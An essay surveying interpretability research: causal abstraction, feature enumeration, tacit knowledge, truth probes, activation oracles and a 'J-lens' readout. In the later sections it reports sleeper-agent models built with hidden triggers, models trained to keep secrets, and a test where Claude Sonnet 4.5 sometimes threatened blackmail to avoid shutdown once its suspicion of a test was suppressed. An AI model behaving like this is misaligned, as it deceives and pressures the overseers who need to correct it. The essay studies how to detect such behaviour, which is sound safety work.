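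This is the right requirement, but it doesn't avoid the earlier difficulties. The explanation's intermediate value is a number such as 9, and the network's is a vector. To compare them, you need a map from one to the other, and the result depends on which maps you allow. There could be one true explanation that the available tests can't identify.

Williams and colleagues don't think there has to be a single true set of parts. They regard causal abstraction as a formal version of the idea that detailed and simplified descriptions of a network can serve different purposes. But this idea doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same degree of simplification.

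They mention a more permissive reply, which is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The comparison only works if the rival explanations agree on every intervention that anyone might care about. If they agree only on the interventions tried so far, at least one explanation will be wrong about some future intervention, possibly one that someone is relying on to make the model safe.

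### The same algorithm in different parts

It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm than to say what the algorithm is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test whether two networks share an algorithm, they make many variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the networks do share one, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second network as to the first. Their congruity score is close to 1 when this holds and close to 0 when it doesn't.

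They checked the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it in RASP, a programming language for transformers, and converted each into 100 networks with different architectures and weights. Four programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 for networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 for a sorting network paired with a counting network, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

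Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit for it, and that Pythia models share another. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The earlier work on Pythia had also found that larger models use more components for the task while the algorithm stays the same, which fits the studies Hu and colleagues cite.

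If these results hold more widely, an explanation found in a small model could apply to a much larger one, as Sun and Toneva suggest for the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. But the method makes its variants by altering components the earlier studies placed outside the circuit. If those studies missed something the model uses, the variants may not all run the same algorithm, and the score would be less reliable.

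## Would a complete list of features tell us what a network knows?

Researchers can test whether a network follows an algorithm only after someone has thought of that algorithm, so a dangerous mechanism that nobody has imagined would go untested. One proposal, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature of a model and check each one. A complete list would include even the dangers nobody had imagined.

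Critics object that a network can know things that no entry on a complete list of its features states. Their arguments vary considerably in how much they prove, and some are much older than the networks themselves.

### What the list was supposed to guarantee

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the hope behind some of Anthropic's early interpretability work. People would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to them or never manipulate them. Claims in machine learning are normally about averages over inputs like those in the training data, but "never" also covers strange inputs that no one has tested. A complete set of features might help because it would be finite and yet, in some sense, cover everything the model does.

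A list of features is attractive because there are far fewer features than combinations of them. Thirty features that are each either on or off have 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years. But if each feature means the same thing whatever the others are doing, we only need to understand the thirty features.

When Anthropic researchers first sketched the idea in 2022, they hoped to show that the features connected with deception play no part in certain circuits. This would take a list of features and a good deal of knowledge about how those features connect. Not finding a "deception" feature was never the whole aim, because, as the researchers pointed out, a model that understands people has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. Olah calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

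The plan works only if the model represents everything as directions (the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis) and people can understand each direction by itself. These two assumptions make up the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Either assumption could be true without the other. A network might represent everything as directions, many of which people can't understand, or it might represent only familiar concepts but in a more complicated form than directions.

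Few researchers defend the strong feature hypothesis when it is stated explicitly. But anyone who expects safety to follow fairly easily once all the features are labeled is assuming something close to it.

### A billion cases and one short rule

Suppose a network receives 30 yes-or-no attributes and has to output whether an odd number of them are true. It can start with "no" and switch the answer at each true attribute. The same rule works for 31 attributes or for 300. A table of every case would need 1,073,741,824 rows for 30 attributes and twice as many for 31, and someone could read every row without noticing the rule.

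A dictionary of latents can turn into a table like this if it grows large enough to list combinations or single activations. Critics compare this to Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man with a perfect memory who can't form abstractions. Funes invents a separate name for every number, so knowing his name for 7,013 doesn't help you with 7,014. He can't understand that this is the opposite of a number system. Ordinary numerals can express numbers nobody has ever written down, because they use ten digits and a rule about position.

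Olah's answer to the problem of size is that features often come in families that vary in a regular way, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, or neurons in language models that respond to a given token in a given language. If a model had such neurons for 10,000 tokens in 20 languages, the list would have 200,000 entries, but a reader would need to learn only one pattern. Large databases are understandable for the same reason. This is a good reply, but it means that the explanation lies in the rule that organises the entries rather than in the entries themselves.

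The counting argument shows that a long list may explain very little, but not that the list leaves anything out. If the network has one direction for each attribute, thirty entries cover its inputs, but a network that checks whether most of the attributes are true would have the same thirty entries. To tell the two networks apart, you would have to add the intermediate steps, such as "an odd number so far". A defender of the list can reasonably say that those steps are features too, so the disagreement is about whether everything a network does between input and output can go on the list.

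### Something has to apply the rule

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue about this kind of gap. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore adds the premise that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because no premise can supply the missing step from premises to conclusion.

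The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule or a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* explains the argument. Following a recipe is itself something people can do well or badly and improve with practice. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, following the recipe would require consulting another rule, and so on.

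One might reply that people follow the rules unconsciously. If this only means that a trained cook no longer needs the recipe, Ryle would agree. If it means that a hidden mechanism uses the recipe, we still have to explain how the mechanism applies it correctly. And if the mechanism responds correctly without using a recipe, then some competence doesn't come from consulting rules.

The regress is easy to see in a very small network. A single neuron can compute "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1). The activations are x, y and the neuron's output. A list of them would leave out the rule that both inputs must be true, which depends on the weights and the bias of −1.

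We could give the rule an activation of its own by adding an input r and computing

ReLU(x + y − r)

When r is 1, the neuron computes "and" as before. When r is 0, the output is above zero if at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". A researcher could now find r, label it "which rule to use", and change the network's behaviour by changing r. But no activation represents the fact that r = 1 means "and". That meaning depends on the weight that connects r to the neuron. We could add another activation to control that weight, but the new activation's effect would also depend on a weight that no activation represents.

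So the features in a network's activations can't contain everything the network knows how to do, but what they leave out might be trivial. An ordinary computer carries out an explicit program using a small set of operations built into its circuits. Someone who had the program and a description of those operations would be missing very little. The regress shows that a network can't have explicit rules for everything it does, but it could in principle have a great many.

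### Knowledge with no entry of its own

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this into a positive theory. In "Styles of Mental Representation", he argues against the assumption that whenever a system computes something about the world, some part of the system must stand for it. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) adopts his division of representations into explicit, implicit and tacit ones.

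Information is explicit if some part of the system encodes it, as a cell in a spreadsheet encodes a price. It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. For example, a system that stores "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" implicitly represents that Socrates is short. Information is tacit if it is present in how the system behaves and is organised, but no separate item encodes it.

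A network that plays chess very likely has an internal representation of the board. But working out where a knight can go on the internal board is much the same problem as working it out on the real one. The network could look up a stored rule about knights, or it could have an assortment of circuits and rough heuristics that together produce legal knight moves. In the second case, it would know how knights move even though no direction in its activations represented the rule.

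Spitzer describes a case from Barbara Webb's research that the philosopher Andy Clark has also discussed. A female cricket finds a male of her own species by his song. She uses a single mechanism for what might look like three tasks: recognising the song, working out where it is coming from, and planning a route. Part of her body transmits sound best at the frequency of her own species' song, and each burst of song triggers her to turn and move briefly. Because the song repeats, she can correct her course as she goes. We might say that she knows where the male is, but she doesn't build a map with the male marked on it.

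Some knowledge also depends on the surroundings. A program that lists every turn from your house to a friend's in a sense contains the friend's address, since following it gets you to the door. But the address isn't written in any line, and the same turns from a different house would lead somewhere else.

Tacit knowledge matters for estimates of how many features a model has. After training a dictionary with 34 million latents, Anthropic researchers suggested that the model might have orders of magnitude more features still to find. One reason is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. But this supports the suggestion only if every fact a model can recall has its own direction. If some facts are tacit, a larger dictionary may never contain entries for them, or may contain entries that the model doesn't use.

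Philosophers disagree about whether tacit representations are representations at all. According to Clark, the cricket manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that an intelligent system has to obtain and use information about its surroundings, and that whatever carries the information is a representation of some kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Ryle as treating an ability as another kind of stored content, because that brings back the problem he was trying to remove. The disagreement hardly matters for enumerative safety, because all sides agree that there may be no separate item to find.

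The chess and cricket examples show only that knowledge can be tacit. No experiment described so far measures how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell thought that knowledge was the wrong kind of thing to look for among a system's parts. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits, its logic and the symbols in its programs. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) adds a level above these, which describes a system only in terms of its goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. Newell connects the three with the principle that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is whatever we have to ascribe to the agent for its behaviour to follow from this principle.

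Programmers already talk this way. They might say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about the rule on repeated positions. They mean that no amount of processing by the program as it stands would lead it to the right move, not that they searched its memory for a sentence about repetition and found none.

Newell argues that no finite structure could contain everything an agent knows about even a single chess position. The agent can work out whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could do so next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved or the other side lost a rook. Such questions have no obvious end, and the answer to any of them might affect the choice of move. A table of all the answers, with the actions they support for each possible goal, would be infinite, so the agent has to work out the answers as it needs them.

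An obvious objection is that both the agent and the board are finite. Newell replies that someone who doesn't know how the agent processes the position can't say in advance how many of these answers it could reach. What an agent knows therefore depends on its procedures as well as its data, which Newell sums up in the equation

Representation = Knowledge + Access

A printed telephone directory shows why access matters. It contains the answers to both "What is Mary's number?" and "Whose number is this?", but finding the first takes seconds and finding the second might take days. A list of the directory's contents would not show this difference.

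This is a strong argument against equating a network's knowledge with a list of its contents, but a much weaker one against a description that covers both contents and procedures. Newell accepts that an observer with a model of the agent's internal processes might be able to predict what the agent would work out, and mechanistic interpretability aims to build such a model.

The knowledge level can't replace that work either. Taken literally, Newell's principle implies that someone who accepts a set of axioms knows everything that follows from them, which is false of any person. Newell calls the level radically incomplete because goals and knowledge alone leave whole ranges of behaviour unexplained. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival. Her lover will open whichever door she points to. Even if we knew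 everything she knows and wants, we couldn't tell which door she will point to. Anyone relying on a model to behave safely needs to predict this kind of choice.

### A counter with nothing to point to

Even if a network has a direction for every step of a calculation, people may not be able to label all the directions. The usual example comes from ordinary programming. To find the square root of a number x, a program can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replace it with the average of the guess and x divided by the guess. A loop counter records how many times it has done this:

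| Loop counter | Guess when x is 9 | Guess when x is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 15.0 |

The program uses the counter to determine when to stop. But the counter goes through the same values whatever x is, so it represents nothing about x or its square root. Suppose a network had a direction that worked like this counter. A researcher who tried to label it the way people label latents, by collecting the inputs on which it was active, would find that those inputs had nothing in common. The researcher would need to understand the procedure before they could understand the direction.

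Nobody has shown that language models contain counters of this kind, and they may be of little use in a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks isn't such a counter, because it describes the text. But ruling such variables out would require the bold claim that one pass through a transformer can do only shallow calculations.

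A latent's label usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, but the latent may play a different role in a particular circuit. In small Pythia models, for instance, some latents carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural through a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man lost". Many of these latents seem to represent something more specific when judged by their strongest examples, but the circuit still uses them to mark whether the noun is plural.

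A label can be correct and still explain little. Suppose a model has a latent for Arabic text. It might be active because the model has detected letters of the Arabic alphabet or because it has recognised Arabic grammar, and the label would be "Arabic" in either case. To explain how the model recognises Arabic, we would still have to find out what activates the latent.

This argument is a reason to doubt that people can understand every entry by itself. Every step could still be a direction, and tracing circuits may help people find out what the less obvious directions are for.

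### A preference that rests on a search

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves are worth considering. The search explores lines of play that begin with those moves, and the program chooses its move largely from the results.

Suppose that AlphaZero chooses move A over move B, and that A really is much stronger. We may be able to read part of the reason from the network, for example if A leads at once to a position that the network rates highly. But the choice may instead come from a very deep search in which the positions after A turned out better on average than those after B. The search stores numbers for each line, and the program must at some point record that it has chosen A. But no single part of the program may contain the reason A is better, because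 that reason is spread over thousands of positions and the procedure that compared them.

A list of every feature in AlphaZero's network therefore wouldn't explain all its choices. The example tells us less about language models, because their architecture doesn't include a search like AlphaZero's and it would be surprising to find a literal one in their weights. But it does show that a system can make excellent decisions for reasons that aren't stored anywhere inside it. This raises a concern for enumerative safety, because many arguments about the dangers of AI are about systems that plan by comparing the consequences of their actions.

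Goals can be tacit too. Through many separate behaviours, many animals act as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without representing that aim anywhere. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, checking every feature would not reveal it.

People can still sometimes extract knowledge from a system like AlphaZero in a form they can learn, even though its moves also depend on search. In 2023, after a good deal of analysis, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players, and expert players who studied them improved.

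### A machine that is only a list

If knowledge can be spread through a system's behaviour in this way, perhaps behaviour alone determines what the system knows. On this view, a system that gives the right answer to every possible question about a subject knows that subject, regardless of how it works inside.

The best-known argument against this view comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that contains only a list of conversations. Programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is finite because only so much text can be typed in that time. When someone types a line, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its answers would always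 be sensible, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block also describes a player called Jones, who plays black against one chess grandmaster and white against another. Jones copies each move one grandmaster makes into the game against the other. Anyone who saw only one of the games would take Jones for a brilliant player.

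The machine could never be built. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for any machine we can coherently describe, including one that could never be built. One could amend the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it gives sensible answers without an enormous search. But that would make intelligence depend partly on how the system produces its answers, as Block set out to prove it does.

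*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows this, so we don't need to appeal to what happens inside.

If Block is right, two systems could behave identically although only one of them understands what it is saying, so behaviour alone doesn't settle what a system knows. That supports looking inside. But the machine is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to understand a network by listing its contents. By Block's account it understands nothing, yet its contents are already a complete list, written in plain English. In principle, someone could check every line and guarantee that the machine would never say anything harmful.

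A real network with a trillion parameters (10¹²) is far too small to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it has to use procedures that each apply to many conversations. Those procedures also determine what it does in conversations that nobody has tested, so they matter more for safety than a record of its past answers.

### Replies from successful feature finding

The strongest reply to these arguments is that looking for explicit features has worked better than many people expected. Researchers have found directions for a wide range of properties, and changing some of them, such as one connected with refusal, reliably changes what a model does. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such directions. Later layers read the residual stream through dot products, so many parts of the network can easily use a property that has its own direction.

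This success partly changed at least one critic's mind. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) doubted that researchers could list a model's features. Reviewing the post more than a year later, Charbel-Raphaël called this view perhaps wrong and admitted having been too confident. Charbel-Raphaël now thought that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well and that enumerative safety might be a possible end point for the field.

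The review still lists several obstacles. A dictionary that captures only 65% of the variance in a model's activations reconstructs a much weaker model, so its list of features leaves out much of what the original can do. Some features may be spread over several layers, or may exist only during a calculation. Others may be beyond human understanding, since language models are already better than people at predicting the next token.

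We also can't tell from labels which features are dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël points out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent for flattery, for example, may only help the model recognise flattery in other people's writing. The original proposal partly allowed for this, because it included finding out which circuits the deception features take part in. But then the list must also include the connections, and even a tiny one-layer model has tens of millions of them.

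Defenders of the strong feature hypothesis can always say that a missing feature will turn up in a larger or better dictionary. The experiments with different random seeds count against this reply, because larger dictionaries matched each other less.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Looking for features can still be useful despite these arguments. Researchers need only one good example to show that a model represents something worrying, however much of its other knowledge is tacit. The arguments do count against claims that a model contains nothing dangerous, because those claims depend on the list being complete and on every entry being understood.

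A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave well until it sees a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then to do something harmful. Charbel-Raphaël was impressed by Anthropic's finding that simple probes can detect such models, and that the probes seemed to generalise surprisingly well. It was still unclear whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. The probes can detect one kind of danger without a list of everything else the model represents.

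A complete list of features would have to include those that researchers didn't know to look for. Charbel-Raphaël expects that a sparse autoencoder trained on the sleeper agent's activations, using only text without the trigger, would have no latent for the hidden deception. The dictionary might describe every activation it had been trained on, and someone could check every label without finding anything wrong.

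## Can a network's states be described as beliefs and goals?

An active "deception" latent doesn't show whether a model is planning to deceive its user or has only noticed deception in someone else. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the attempt to find this out propositional interpretability.

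### From "bridge" to a goal

Suppose a latent for "bridge" is active in a model that plans delivery routes. We then know what the model is dealing with, but "bridge" is not a proposition, because it can't be true or false in the way "the bridge is closed" can. Even if "bridge" and "closed" are both active, we can't conclude that the model represents "the bridge is closed", because the same two concepts occur in "the bridge is not closed". Chalmers gives the example of "kill" and "humans", which would be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

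Even the whole proposition leaves out the system's attitude to it. A route planner that believes the bridge is closed will send the driver another way. A saboteur wants the bridge to be closed, and someone drawing up an emergency plan may only suppose it is, to work out what would follow. Chalmers also counts intentions and credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) as attitudes.

Attitudes such as beliefs can be active or standing. You still believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep, though you aren't thinking about it. Chalmers calls active attitudes occurrent and standing ones dispositional, and expects a neural network's occurrent attitudes to be in its activations and its dispositional attitudes to be in its weights. So a method that reads the activations on one input can at best find the attitudes that are active on that input.

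Beliefs are usually thought to require a mind, and many people doubt that a network has one. Chalmers avoids this problem by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which need to share only some of the functions of beliefs and desires. Even a thermostat has two, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

### A log of thoughts

The long-term goal that Chalmers proposes is thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about an AI system's computation, and about its surroundings where they matter, and put out a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, a very simple log might contain these entries:

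| Attitude | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Queen to f8 |

The log gives the reason for the move, since the second goal follows from the first goal and the judgement. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every possible q, and the list would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, logging only the most important ones, or letting people search for those they care about. A better logger would also show which earlier attitudes led to each new one and which mechanism produced it.

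To write such entries, a researcher needs to explain what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of content. One is based on information, so that a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present. The other is based on use, so that a state represents cats if it leads the system to talk about cats or look for them. Most interpretability methods rely mainly on one of these ideas.

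Causal tracing uses activation patching to find the internal states a model uses to recall a fact. Researchers corrupt the words "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt and find the layers where patching in the original activations restores the answer "Paris". They can also edit the layer they find so that the model says the tower is in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

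Probes rely mostly on information. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a probe can read whether a black piece is on a given square, and changing the state it reads changes the network's moves. This is good evidence for something like a belief about the board. But each proposition needs its own probe, and the researcher must already know when the proposition is true to train it. Chalmers describes a partial solution that uses separate probes to find names and countries, and another to find which name the model has linked to which country, as in "Greg lives in Italy".

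Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, and Chalmers thinks they could already be used to log a model's concepts. They are much less suited to logging propositions, since no dictionary could have a latent for every proposition. It can also be unclear whether a latent's label refers to a concept or a habit. A "sycophancy" latent may be active whenever the model flatters someone, which a model could do without a concept of sycophancy.

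A model's written reasoning looks most like a thought log because it comes in sentences and sometimes includes goals. However, it often misstates some of the model's reasons and omits others. Chalmers concludes that all these methods make some progress but that none is broad and reliable. They are weakest on goals because nearly all the experiments concern what a model takes to be true.

### What would make a state a belief?

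If a model marked each statement internally as true or false, a probe might be able to read the mark even when the model was lying. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
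- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, and rewording a statement doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works on different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief when it produces its output.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but also the most likely to mislead. Researchers have to train probes on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and on those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online or being something that most Westerners believe, so a probe could learn one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Other properties pass this test too, though, since what most Westerners believe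 is also fairly consistent.

Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added statements containing "not", the probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this failure by training probes at every layer. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always ranks the false statement higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

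An accuracy of 0 on negated statements is more informative than 0.5, because the probe must be detecting something reliably. It might be detecting whether the city and the country match. A match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false, so the probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one. By the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also worked on negated ones. An accurate probe in an early layer had therefore detected something that only correlated with truth in its training data.

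*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negation depends more on the model than on the probe. But it counts any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard for a lie detector.

Uniformity is more doubtful. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take some working out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction. For sums with more than one operation, even probes trained on similar sums did badly. The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. They read only the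 last token and tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results. It compares five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, and finds that a probe for one kind often fails on another. A probe trained on all five at once does well, so a general direction exists alongside the narrow ones. But the narrow directions are better for steering the model. The direction that best meets the uniformity condition is therefore not the one that best meets the use condition, which makes it harder to identify a single place where a model keeps its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense, without having one belief-like representation.

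It is also harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical feature. If you switch "keys" from plural to singular inside a model, you know that the verb should change. But the effect of changing a belief also depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and finding that the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. This would be good evidence that the model uses the belief if it was trying to help. A model that was trying to get someone wet would use the same belief to give the opposite advice.

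*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the worry that an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief, as a page in an encyclopaedia does. On this account, beliefs are distinctive because truth is the standard for them, so a false belief is defective as a belief, whereas a false supposition has nothing wrong with it. To apply this to a network, we would have to say what makes one of its states defective, and we can't learn that from a probe's accuracy alone.

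### Asking another model

Instead of training a new probe for every question, researchers can train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this with a copy of the model under study. They write a prompt that contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a piece of text is positive. At each placeholder they add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h, after rescaling it to the same length:

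h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The copy, called an activation oracle, then answers in words. It is trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the instructions a model was given, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after the activations it receives.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. This is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. On models that follow hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

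An oracle might also succeed by text inversion, in which it works out what the original text said and answers from that, as a good reader of the text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and gave each model a prompt containing only a name, so the oracles had to get the facts from the activations. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while open models without the oracle training were right about 5% of the time. The low scores may be partly due to the models themselves, which gave the right fact over 80% of the time when asked an open question but did little better than chance when the same question required a yes or no.

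The greater danger is that an oracle's wrong answers read just like its correct ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate, and tries to reduce such problems by training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which further training leaves an oracle unable to report a particular concept even though it may be present in the activations. An oracle's failure to mention a harmful goal is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

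Asking what a model believes can also presuppose that it has a belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. One version of the prompt makes the oracle choose between two words, one for each answer, and the researchers compare the words' scores, averaged over both orders. This measures which answer the activations lean toward, but it would give a number even if the model had no belief on the matter.

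Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for putting activations into words without asking questions about them. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. This encourages descriptions that preserve the information in the activation. But as with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a description could help the second model and still mislead a person.

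### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reported a cheaper way to read some of what a model is currently working on. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

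word scores = U · norm(J · h)

where norm is the usual rescaling step and U is the model's own final matrix. The highest scores belong to words that the activation would, in general, make the model more likely to say at some point. The researchers call this tool the J-lens, and call the part of the activations that a few such words can account for the J-space.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens partway through the layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. So the model uses these patterns, and several different computations use the same one.

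*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space with the rest of the activations. The J-space part of a concept's vector typically accounts for only 6–7% of its variance. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category and then name it, and swapped the concept for another before the model answered. The new concept was among the model's top five answers 59% of the time when they swapped only the J-space part, and 5% of the time when they swapped only the rest, scaled to the same size.

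In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on something like a suspicion that the scenario was a test.

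However, the J-lens shows only concepts, as a list of single tokens. According to the paper, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. Nor does a readout show the model's attitude to a concept, such as whether it is planning something or observing it. "Fake" appears when the model reads search results that someone else has rigged to manipulate it, but also when the deceiver is the model itself, after being trained to write sabotaged code. "Blackmail" appears as Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads about the affair, although the model doesn't go on to blackmail anyone. To tell a plan from an observation, the researchers had to consider the situation and what the model did next. Anthropic says that these experiments don't show that Claude has experiences.

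### One detour, two minds

Better tools might not be enough, because more than one set of beliefs and goals can fit the same evidence. Imagine two drivers who can cross a bridge that may be closed or take a longer road. The first gives a credence of 0.2 to the bridge being closed and would mind the delay as much as a loss of 100 points. The second gives it a credence of 0.4 and would mind the delay half as much:

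0.2 × 100 = 0.4 × 50 = 20

Both drivers will take the longer road whenever it loses them fewer than 20 points, so we can't tell from their choice of route which driver is which. We could tell them apart by offering a bet on whether the bridge is closed, since they would accept different odds. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can't really pay a language model, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money. Even with people, we could explain an unexpected bet by changing our minds about how much they like gambling.

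W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that conflicting translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do. Donald Davidson, who extended the problem to beliefs, thought that an interpreter has to assume the other person is mostly rational and mostly right. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that even such assumptions may leave several incompatible sets of attitudes for an AI agent. A thought log would then depend partly on choices its makers made before looking at the system. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that an agent's attitudes are those the best interpretation assigns to it.

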